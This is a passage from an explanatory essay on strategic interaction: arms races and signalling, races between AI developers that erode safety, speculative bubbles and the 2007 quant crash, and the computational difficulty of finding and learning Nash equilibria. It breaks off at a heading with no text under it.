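With a 1% chance of a committed aggressor and the other numbers as above, both sides stay unarmed about 63% of the time in this equilibrium, whereas without talk they never both do. As the chance of a committed aggressor approaches zero, so does the probability of an arms race. At 10%, however, the equations for the cutoffs have no solution, so this equilibrium does not exist.

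Naval history has examples of each kind of message. In 1912 Britain tried to avert a battleship race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913. Germany took a hard line and the race went on. In 1935 the two countries agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one. The British knew that Hitler's real strength was hard to assess, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler later renounced the agreement. Baliga and Sjöström classify him as an insincere dove and suggest that both sides may have been sincere in the test ban treaty of 1963.

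This history supports the model only weakly. We learn which doves were insincere only after they break their word, and a model that allows for both sincere and insincere doves can fit nearly any treaty. But the 1935 accord does show that a precise numerical limit did not protect against a partner who did not intend to keep to it.

### What the two kinds of model predict

In both Richardson's model and Baliga and Sjöström's, countries can race without wanting to, so we can't tell from a race alone which model is right. The models differ in what would stop the race. Richardson's equations don't include communication, and his countries stop only if their reactions, fatigue, grievances or present arms change. In Baliga and Sjöström's strategic model, a conversation may be enough. Reliable knowledge of either government's cost of arming may also be enough, as long as that cost is not too low,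 because the spiral depends on doubt about both governments' costs.

The two models also differ on timing. Richardson's countries respond to weapons that already exist, so their race takes years to build up. Strategic governments can arm immediately against weapons they expect a rival to build. A sudden change after a speech or a new invention is therefore easier to explain with the strategic model, while steady growth fits either.

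The models overlap because planners sometimes adopt a rule deliberately. Before the First World War, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Smith also reports that the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from optimal strategies in a nuclear war. An equation for rule-followers may therefore describe planners quite well, as long as their reasons for following the rule stay the same.

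### Knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes that more information makes a race to build the first powerful AI more dangerous, although knowing more might be expected to help if doubt feeds arms races.

In one model of a race to build AI, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

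The table gives the probability of disaster in equilibrium for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Maximum capability 1 | Maximum capability 2 | Maximum capability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 23% |

The danger falls as capability becomes more important, because skipping precautions then gains a team less ground, but it never falls as the teams learn more. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the team behind would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With enmity at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Teams that know nothing about capabilities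 cannot tell how close the race is, so they do not adjust their safety to it.

Enmity and the number of teams also affect the risk. With a maximum capability of 2, halving enmity reduces the risk under public information from 42% to 23%. Among teams that know nothing, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%.

The result on information depends on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck, so a small lead improves a team's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Rivals then cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close in capability, but compete less if they learn that they are far apart. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead nearly decides the race. In other races it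 is safer, because the drop in competition outweighs the cuts to safety.

Better information might have prevented the race to build the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would not succeed in building one.

Inspections can also backfire by revealing information that prompts an attack. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) presents a simple model in which a small country does not know whether a powerful neighbour is fearful or greedy. A fearful neighbour attacks if it learns that the small country has dangerous weapons, and a greedy one attacks if it learns that there are none. If the small country reveals nothing, either type may hold back. Compulsory inspections would remove the uncertainty that restrains them. Whether openness helps therefore depends on how the rival would respond to what it learns.

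### Races to build AI

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race. The analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

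The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the groups at 60% and 90%. A separate measure of people's attitude to risk did not predict their choices either, but the rival's last move did. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. People who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead.

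The researchers looked for these last patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. The effect of being behind is also less secure than the title suggests, because it loses statistical significance if the model leaves out each player's first choice. The experiment also leaves out the main externality, since a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, while a disaster in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe hits everyone. Still, the results suggest that people in a race match their rival even when they alone bear the risk.

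Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors as an argument against restraint, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. The paper warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the 2013 model, such officials would have an enmity close to 1. The paper also predicts that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China, the presumed rivals, to cooperate on safety research.

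Racing also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model in which AI is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. When the system is about to leave that range, the developer has to hold back, and competition makes this harder. Fearon's commitment problem may arise too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a state might attack before its rival develops superintelligence, mainly because no promise about how the rival would use it would be credible.

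When a developer says it would rather slow down but carries on, people commonly read it either as sincere and willing to stop if the others did, or as wanting to win and talking of slowing down for good publicity. Both kinds of developer behave the same way as long as their rivals keep going. Their words don't distinguish them either, since in Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium the most peaceful and the most aggressive governments send the same message. Better evidence would be a commitment that a developer would readily accept if it wanted to slow down but not if it wanted to win, such as a limit that its rivals could check and that would bind it only if they accepted it too.

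## Why do bubbles form among traders who know the price is too high?

A bubble can be harder to stop than an arms race, because some of the people who recognise it are making money from it.

An asset's fundamental value is what its future payments are worth today, allowing for the wait and the risk. A bubble is a price that stays above this value because buyers expect to resell the asset for more than they paid.

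### A bubble that gives every buyer a fair return

Suppose a share pays $5 a year forever and investors can earn 5% elsewhere. Its fundamental value is $100, since $100 invested at 5% also brings in $5 a year. But buyers also earn a fair return at any price of the form

p_t = p_f + cR^t

where p_t is the price in year t, p_f is the fundamental value, R is 1 plus the interest rate, and c is the size of the bubble at the start. The condition behind the formula, which Brunnermeier gives in a set of lecture slides, is that the bubble part of the price must equal its expected value next year, discounted at the interest rate. The bubble part pays no dividend, so it has to grow as fast as money in the bank. The table starts with a bubble of $10.

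| Year | Fundamental value | Bubble | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $10.00 | $110.00 |
| 1 | $100 | $10.50 | $110.50 |
| 10 | $100 | $16.29 | $116.29 |
| 50 | $100 | $114.67 | $214.67 |
| 100 | $100 | $1,315.01 | $1,415.01 |

Somebody who pays $110 in year 0 has, a year later, a $5 dividend and a share that sells for $110.50. The total is $115.50, exactly 5% more than the purchase price. The buyer may know that the dividends are worth only $100 and still have no reason to regret the purchase. If the bubble has a one in ten chance of bursting each year, it must grow by 16.7% in every year it survives to make up for the risk.

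### Why rational traders should never let a bubble start

The formula works only if there will always be another buyer. Suppose the company has promised to buy back the share for $100 in year 50, just after paying that year's dividend. A buyer in year 49 will receive $105 a year later and so will pay at most $100. A buyer in year 48 can work this out and will also pay at most $100, and so on back to year 0. This reasoning, called backward induction, rules out a bubble of any size, just as it should have ended cooperation in Ostrom's laboratory commons.

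In 1982 the economist Jean Tirole reached a similar conclusion for traders who have different information. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Levin, 2006) summarises his result as showing that speculative bubbles cannot exist if all traders are rational and start from the same prior beliefs. When people trade only to make a profit, one side's gain is the other side's loss. A buyer offered the asset at $110 should therefore ask what the seller knows. Once each side has taken into account that the other is willing to trade, they cannot both expect to gain, so they do not trade.

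Real markets also contain less careful traders. But the economist Eugene Fama argued in 1965 that enough sophisticated traders would burst a bubble before it got far. They would sell the overpriced asset or sell it short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

### How long to ride

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) describes a market where professional traders together have enough money to end a bubble but let it grow. The bubble begins with other investors, who believe a new technology has permanently raised growth and keep buying. Abreu and Brunnermeier take this enthusiasm as given and ask why the professionals do not correct the price.

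For example, suppose the price of a share climbs by about 4% a month and the interest rate is zero. At first the company's prospects justify the rise. Then the fundamental value stops at $100 while the price keeps climbing. The chance of this happening in any month is 1%, and nobody sees it happen. Over the next 24 months the professionals notice one after another, and none of them can tell whether they are among the first or the last. No professional is rich enough to move the price alone. The price falls back to $100 once three-quarters of them have sold, or after 36 months if they haven't by then.

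A professional earns 4% for each extra month in the market, unless the crash comes first. This example assumes that all professionals wait equally long between noticing that the price is too high and selling. A trader whose turn has come to sell can see that the price has not crashed, so fewer than three-quarters of the others have sold. The crash must therefore come within the next 18 months (three-quarters of 24), and the chance of it coming in the next month is roughly one in 18. Levin's version of the equations gives an exact figure of 6.1%. The expected loss from staying another month is this chance multiplied by the fall in price.

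| Months each trader waits | Age of the bubble at the crash | Fall in price | Expected loss from staying another month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 51% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 24 months | 62% | 3.7% |
| 8.9 | 27 months | 66% | 4.0% |
| 12 | 30 months | 70% | 4.2% |

If the others sell as soon as they notice the price is too high, staying another month costs 3.1% and earns 4%, so it pays to wait. If the others wait a year, it pays to sell sooner. In equilibrium everyone waits almost nine months. By the time the price crashes, it has reached $293, every professional has known for about three months that it was too high, and a quarter of them still hold the share.

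Backward induction makes traders sell earlier, but it doesn't prevent the bubble. A trader who expected nobody else to sell would wait 14.8 months before selling. If everyone did that, the crash would come before month 36, so each trader would prefer to wait only 12.7 months. Expecting the others to reason the same way, each would then shorten the wait to 11.2 months, then 10.3. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, similar reasoning continued until every government armed. Here it stops at 8.9 months, because an earlier crash is also smaller, which makes staying in the market less risky. If all the professionals knew when the bubble had begun, the reasoning would continue until nobody was willing to wait, and there would be no bubble.

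The result also depends on how slowly the professionals notice. If they took 30 months to notice instead of 24, they would wait so long to sell that their selling would never burst the bubble, and the bubble would last the full 36 months.

### Everyone knows, but not that everyone knows

By month 24 every professional in the example knows that the price is too high. But the last one to notice cannot rule out being the first, in which case some of the others would not notice for another two years. It would therefore take until month 48 for everybody to know that everybody knows, and until month 72 for everybody to know that this is so. The overpricing would never become common knowledge, however long the bubble lasted.

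Public news can therefore cause a crash even if it contains nothing new about the company. Abreu and Brunnermeier show that an unexpected event can serve as a signal for everyone who has noticed the bubble to sell at once. If too few have noticed, their selling fails to burst the bubble, which then becomes stronger for a while. Traders infer from its survival that it is younger than some of them had feared, so even those who had left the market buy back in. An event on a date everyone knows in advance can't serve as this signal, because each trader would want to sell just before the others did.

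Common knowledge that the price is too high would end this bubble, although common knowledge did not prevent overuse of the commons. The professionals have little reason to create this common knowledge, because their failure to coordinate harms other people more than it harms them, and as a group they profit at the expense of the enthusiasts.

The model makes the convenient assumption that sales have no effect on the price until three-quarters of the professionals have sold. If each sale moved the price slightly, traders could work out from it when the bubble had started. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledge this and expect their main results to still hold with noisier prices, but they do not prove it.

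### Hedge funds in 1999 and a bank in 1720

Hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, are probably the real investors closest to the professionals in the model. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined the shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to the American regulator from 1998 to 2000. Technology shares rose to very high prices in those years and began to collapse in March 2000. At the peak, the most highly priced technology shares made up 31% of the hedge funds' holdings, compared with 21% of the market.

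Between June and September 1999, the funds raised technology stocks from 16% to 29% of their reported holdings, just before prices nearly doubled. The reports left out short sales, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked whether the funds' returns moved with technology stocks. The returns did, which means hidden bets against the bubble had not cancelled out the reported holdings.

The managers seem to have noticed that the shares were overpriced, because they tended to reduce their holdings of individual technology companies before those companies' prices collapsed, and moved into others that were still rising. Their technology picks beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while their other picks showed no clear advantage. The sample covers only 12 quarters, so luck may account for some of this. The funds in the study owned just 0.3% of all American shares, so it shows how they behaved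 but not that they drove prices up.

Two of the best-known managers made opposite choices. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy technology stocks, and clients withdrew about a quarter of one Tiger fund's assets in the last three months of 1999. In March 2000, just as technology stocks began to fall, Robertson announced that the fund would close. Soros Fund Management raised the proportion of technology stocks in its portfolio from under 20% to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999. It attracted new money, then suffered losses when the market fell. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," said Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran its main fund.

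Robertson's experience suggests that managers may also ride a bubble because they could lose clients by missing out on it. An older case helps to separate this motive from guesses about when other professionals will sell. In 1720 shares in the South Sea Company, a British trading company, soared and then collapsed. Temin and Voth (2004), in *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, used daily trading records to study Hoare's Bank, a young London bank that bought the shares although it knew they were overpriced. The bank did not face the pressures of managing other people's investments, and restrictions on short selling do not explain its behaviour either. Temin and Voth conclude that rational investors may attack a bubble only when some event coordinates them.

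According to the introduction to their paper, reprinted in Climateer Investing's *How to Ride Market Manias* (2014), the bank made a profit of over £28,000 at a time when a middle-class family could live comfortably on £200 a year. Isaac Newton, by contrast, sold early at a profit of £3,500, then bought back in and lost £20,000, according to Abreu and Brunnermeier.

Recognizing the bubble did not guarantee good timing. Thomas Guy, another investor in the company, sold shares at an average of £420, about half the later peak (Financial History, 2018). He also sold call options, which gave buyers the right to purchase shares at a fixed price, and lost money on them because they expired about a month before prices plunged.

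We cannot judge from one bank and a few famous investors how common such behaviour was. In *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, Braggion, Frehen and Jerphanion examined every trade in the shares of three major British companies during the bubble and found that people who traded with borrowed money chased rising prices and lost heavily. This fits the model, which requires such people as well as the professionals, but it also suggests that ordinary bad judgement caused a good part of the bubble.

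Broader evidence comes from the technology bubble. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) reports that institutions bought more of the newly issued technology shares than individuals did up to March 2000, then sold on a large scale while individuals bought even faster. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts a common sell-off, but large investors who all changed their minds at once would also have produced one.

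### Was the price really too high?

All this evidence assumes that there was a bubble, and some economists doubt that anyone can identify one. Fundamental value depends on forecasts, and a small change in a forecast can change it greatly. If dividends grow at a constant rate, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate. With a dividend of $2 and a required return of 7%, the share is worth $50 if dividends grow by 3% a year, $100 if they grow by 5%, and $200 if they grow by 6%. A fall in price from $200 to $50 might therefore mean that a bubble has burst, or only that investors have learned something that lowered their growth forecasts.

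Uncertainty about growth can also raise a share's value. If growth is equally likely to be 3% or 6%, the share is worth $125 on average, but only $80 if growth is certain to be 4.5%. So high prices for young companies with unknown prospects are not necessarily a mistake. Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, leave open whether even that bubble existed. Peter Garber, an economist whom Temin and Voth cite, thinks markets worked reasonably well under uncertainty during the South Sea episode and the Dutch tulip mania.

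In slides about their hedge fund study, Brunnermeier and Nagel say they assume there was a bubble and try to understand it. They have some grounds for the assumption. By one estimate they cite, prices at the peak implied that earnings across the whole internet sector would grow faster than those of some of the fastest-growing individual firms in the past, and that investors would accept a return of zero for decades.

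We can sometimes test for mispricing without knowing what a company is worth. Dale, Johnson and Tang (2005), in *Financial markets can go mad*, compared South Sea shares with subscription receipts, which gave buyers a claim on the same shares and were paid for in instalments. The two prices should have stayed closely related whatever the company's prospects. Dale and colleagues present the gaps between them as evidence of irrational behaviour. But this evidence concerns confused investors, whereas the professionals in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model know the price is too high.

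### Bubbles in the laboratory

In a laboratory market the experimenter sets the fundamental value, so nobody can dispute it. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published the standard design in 1988. *To See is To Believe* (Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan, 2013) uses a typical version, in which ten people trade shares over 15 periods. After each period every share pays a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 units with equal probability, or 24 on average. The shares are worthless after the last dividend, so a share is worth 360 units in the first period, 336 in the second and 24 in the last.

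The instructions contain a table of these values, so participants don't have to work them out. Their trading still tends to produce bubbles and crashes. Smith and his colleagues thought that participants probably understood the table but could not be sure how others would use it. Someone who expects others to overpay has good reason to buy above the listed value and resell.

A later experiment by Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott showed that speculation could not fully explain the bubbles. They prohibited buyers from reselling, which removed any reason to speculate, but many people still paid prices that were certain to lose them money. Some participants were evidently confused, perhaps because they expected a share to hold its value as real shares often do. Other researchers then found that training people to understand the shares' falling value made the bubbles much smaller.

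Cheung and colleagues noticed that this training had always been public, so participants learned both how to value the share and that everyone else had had the same training. To separate the two effects, they had people calculate a share's value in every period, working back from the last, once as a buyer and once as a seller. In some markets, all ten traders did this and knew that the others had too. In others, all ten did it but knew only that ten of the 20 people in the room had, not that those ten would be trading with one another.

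When the training was public, prices stayed significantly closer to fundamental value than in markets without training. When it was not public, the result was in between. Both trained groups had shown that they understood the share, since trading could not begin until they had answered every question correctly. The difference between these two groups therefore came from what traders knew about one another.

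The experiment had only six markets of each kind, and a person who has answered 30 questions about a table may still trade badly. Cheung and colleagues also do not claim to have created common knowledge of rationality, because they did not measure what participants believed about one another's beliefs. But the experiment is good evidence that individual understanding removes only part of a bubble, and that removing more of it also takes some assurance that the other traders understand.

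### When good strategies collide

Traders may also not know how many others are making the same trades. In August 2007 this hurt some of the world's most sophisticated funds, which used computer models to buy some shares and sell others short in roughly equal amounts, so that moves in the overall market would have little effect on them. They suffered severe losses on Tuesday 7 August and Wednesday 8 August, although the market as a whole barely moved, and lost more on Thursday. Prices largely recovered on Friday, but by then many funds had cut their positions and missed part of the rebound. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% that month.

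*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposes that at least one large fund or bank had to sell a portfolio of this kind very quickly, possibly to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of the shares it owned, and its purchases raised the prices of those it had sold short. Other funds used similar methods and held many of the same positions, so they lost money too. They reduced their risk by making the same trades, which moved prices further.

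Borrowing makes this kind of spiral much faster. In a simplified example, a fund has $100 of its own capital, borrows $700, and owns $800 of shares. If the shares fall by 2%, the fund loses $16 and has $84 of capital left. To get back to $8 of shares per $1 of capital, it has to sell $112 of shares, or 14% of its holdings. The sale is prudent for the fund, but it pushes the price down further and hurts every other fund that owns the same shares.

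Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading records and call their hypotheses tentative. They simulated a simple strategy that buys yesterday's losing shares and sells yesterday's winners, and it lost money in the same week as the real funds. The same strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, during an earlier hedge fund crisis. By 2007, far more money had gone into such strategies, their profits had shrunk, and funds had borrowed more to keep up their returns. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), Khandani and Lo later used transaction data to date the main sell-off to the morning of Monday 6 August, and concluded that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had temporarily withdrawn money from the market starting on 8 August.

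A better model for picking shares might not have protected a fund, because it could have led to the same crowded positions. Managers would have needed to know how much money was invested in similar strategies and how quickly the funds using them might have to close their positions. In 2007 Khandani and Lo expected another forced sale to do less damage in the near future, because everybody had learned from the first one how crowded the strategy was.

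## Why can planners not work out in advance where the group will end up?

It is harder to forecast what rival funds are about to sell than to forecast an eclipse, because a fund manager may change plans after guessing what everybody else expects, while astronomers' predictions have no effect on the moon.

### Holmes, Moriarty and public forecasts

The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story, first in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and again in a 1935 essay on perfect foresight. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover to escape abroad, and his enemy Moriarty follows on a faster one. Holmes should get off early at Canterbury if Moriarty expects him to go to Dover, but stay on to Dover if Moriarty anticipates that, and so on without end. Morgenstern concluded that only an arbitrary decision, and no amount of foresight, could end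 this chain.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Morgenstern assign payoffs to the chase. Moriarty gains 100 if he catches Holmes and loses 50 if Holmes escapes through Dover. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, the chase continues and both get 0. Whatever Moriarty gains, Holmes loses. In the only equilibrium, both men choose at random. Moriarty goes to Dover and Holmes gets off at Canterbury, each with a probability of 60%. Moriarty then expects to gain 40 at either station, so he has no reason to change his odds, and neither does Holmes. Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. Even though both men can work out these probabilities, they can't work out which station the other will choose.

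Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast about people can come true, although the story, like Merton's self-defeating prophecy, might suggest otherwise. Suppose an agency forecasts next year's wheat price, and farmers plant more when the forecast is high, so that a forecast of p dollars a tonne leads to an actual price of 300 − p/2. A forecast of $240 then leads to a price of $180, but a forecast of $200 leads to a price of $200. A forecast that comes true exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. However, the forecaster has to know how people will respond, and people have to rely on that one forecast.

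Planners often have to make their own predictions of what others will do. In a game that economists use to study this, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random should choose 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22, and one who expects them to choose 22 should choose 15. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses 0.

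In Rosemarie Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), the average first guess was about 37, so the winning number was about 24. When readers of the *Financial Times* played in 1997, the average was 18.9 and the winning number was 13. Anyone who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 lost. To win, players had to guess how far the others had reasoned, much as traders in a bubble have to guess who else has noticed it. Nagel's players moved towards 0 when they repeated the game, so the equilibrium predicted the direction of change much better than the result of the first round.

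### A forecast that fails once everyone shares it

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), the economist Brian Arthur imagined 100 people who decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. They enjoy it only if fewer than 60 come. They decide separately, knowing only how many came in past weeks. All 100 go if they all believe a forecast of 40, and nobody goes if they all believe a forecast of 80. No shared forecast can be right, because attendance jumps from 100 to 0 when the forecast reaches 60. Grunberg and Modigliani's result does not cover such jumps. Differences in taste could remove the jump. For example, if people's tolerance for crowds ranged evenly from 0 to 100, a forecast of 50 would bring in about 50 people.

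Arthur then simulated people who disagreed about the forecast. Each had several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average soon settled near 60. On average, about 60% of the rules in use forecast that the bar would not be crowded. As in Ostrom's laboratory commons, the group's total was easier to predict than its members' choices.

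Physicists reduced the problem to the minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997. An odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few fixed strategies for choosing a side based on the last few results, and uses the one with the best record. Robert Savit, Radu Manuca and Rick Riolo found in 1999 that how well the players do depends on how many past results they remember. With 101 players and a very short memory, many follow the same strategy at once, and fewer players win than if everyone had tossed a coin. With a memory of about five or six results they do better than coin tossers, but this advantage fades with a much longer memory. The players in both models only extrapolate from past results, so they are closer to rule-following components than to strategic planners.

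### Too many equilibria, and no quick way to find one

Planners who look for an equilibrium instead of using forecasting rules will find a great many in El Farol. It is an equilibrium for exactly 59 people to go, because they all enjoy themselves and anyone who joined them would make the bar too crowded. There are about 2 × 10^28 ways to choose the 59, and even if everyone knows this, the payoffs give nobody a reason to expect one of these equilibria more than another. In another equilibrium, everyone goes with the same probability, which is a little under 60% if people gain as much from a good evening as they lose from a bad one. Attendance then still varies by about five people from week to week, and the bar is too crowded about half the time.

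In other games it is hard to find even one equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has one, if players may choose at random. But the proof does not give a fast way to find it. If two players have 50 moves each, each player might be choosing from any of about 10^15 sets of moves, which makes about 10^30 pairs of sets. Once we know the right pair, ordinary algebra gives the probabilities, but there are far too many pairs to check them all.

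Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, explain why a much better method probably doesn't exist. Imagine a building with an astronomical number of rooms, each with at most one way in and one way out. We start in a room that has an exit but no entrance. The path from there must end somewhere, but the only obvious way to find the end is to walk. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to this puzzle, and finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of them, even with only two players. A fast method for all games would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly, which would mean that P = PPAD. Few computer scientists expect this, but nobody has ruled it out.

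Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." This warning is about games in general, and many particular games are easy to solve. The n-user commons took only a few lines of algebra to solve, and fast methods exist for any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

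Planners might also settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by switching. Some of these are easy to find. An algorithm that Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis published in 2023 quickly finds choices for two players from which neither could gain more than a third of the range of payoffs by switching. A later one, cited in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), does slightly better. But when the allowed gain is small enough, the best known method takes roughly N^log N steps for a game with N moves per player. With 1,000 moves and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10^30 steps. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that no method can do much better if solving the puzzle with the rooms takes exponential time.

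### What AI proofs changed in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*. The hypothesis concerned problems of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. It held that the time a computer needs to do this grows exponentially with the number of variables. The models found slightly faster algorithms.

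The disproof affects one result about planners who want a good equilibrium rather than any equilibrium. In *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time*, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein used the hypothesis to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff takes a long time, so their argument now rests on a false premise. A slightly weaker version of their result probably survives, because a weaker hypothesis is still plausible. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to carry many of the old results over to that hypothesis with a small loss of strength. Rubinstein's assumption is separate but may need similar weakening, since we can also write the puzzle with the rooms as a list of conditions on true-or-false variables.

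The basic hardness of finding a Nash equilibrium does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis. Other AI work has tended to support the view that equilibria are hard to find. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) conjectured in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* that the problem stays hard even if a few players may be far from their best response and the rest need only be close to it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a preprint, *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*, on the kind of reduction the conjecture calls for.

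### What players can learn from one another's moves

Economists have often replied that players don't need to calculate an equilibrium because they will reach it through experience. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell tested this idea in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003). They assumed that players see what the others do but don't know the others' payoffs, and that everyone adjusts smoothly in response to present behaviour, without random experiments. They showed that no adjustment rule of this kind leads to equilibrium in every game.

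In the game of matching pennies, Ann wins if two coins show the same side, and Bob wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Suppose Bob already does so, but Ann plays heads 70% of the time. Ann earns the same whatever she plays, so she has no reason to change. Her equilibrium odds are those that make Bob indifferent between heads and tails, so she can't calculate them without knowing his payoffs. With different payoffs for Bob, 70% could be her equilibrium choice. A rule that uses only her own payoffs and never moves players away from an equilibrium must therefore leave her at 70% in this game too.

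In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered perfectly rational players who do not know each other's exact payoffs, which differ from those of matching pennies by small random amounts. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when exactly indifferent between moves. With these payoffs that almost never happens, so each player nearly always has a definite best move. If Bob learned to predict Ann's move, he would exploit it, and Ann would see this and change her behaviour. Foster and Young proved that, whatever learning rule the players use, their predictions remain substantially wrong a good part of the time. The result requires perfect rationality. Foster and Young later described players who occasionally experiment at random and spend most of their time near an equilibrium.

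Random experiments can take a very long time, though. In the known rules that work, a player who notices that she could do better switches to a random move, so the group in effect searches through every combination. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that no rule can avoid an exponential delay in the worst case. With n players who have two moves each, there are games that need at least 2^(cn) rounds, where c is a positive constant, before most players are even close to a best response. If c were 0.1, a group of 300 would need about a billion rounds. The proof requires no unproven assumption about computers, and it holds even if each player has unlimited computing power. The delay arises because the information is spread among the players, much as Hayek described for an economy.

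### Is there a rule that always leads to equilibrium?

Even players who know each other's payoffs may not reach a Nash equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that for some games, every rule by which players adjust continuously, without memory or randomness, fails to reach one from some starting points. The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. A rule that brought every starting point to the loop would be like pulling every point of a rubber disc to its rim without tearing it, which is impossible. The result also holds for approximate equilibria, with errors of up to about 9% of the payoff range.

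*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that this theorem covers less than it seems to. A continuous loop of equilibria requires an exact numerical coincidence among the payoffs, which almost no game has. The theorem also uses a very strict definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, the simple rule of picking an equilibrium and heading straight for it works from every starting point.

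The rule isn't much use, because players must know the equilibrium before they can take the first step. Biggar and colleagues prove this by supposing that a program could quickly calculate the direction of travel from any point. We could run it at one point, draw a line in the direction it gives, and search the line for an equilibrium, which they show takes little time. The program would therefore solve any game quickly, and P would equal PPAD. They conjecture that P would also equal PPAD if any rule with easily calculated steps led to equilibrium in all games. The conjecture remains open. It is hard to prove because such a rule might take exponentially many steps, and they give reasons to think that the usual methods of proof won't settle it. The planners' obstacle is therefore more likely to be the amount of calculation than the shape of the game.

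### Chaotic learning in random games

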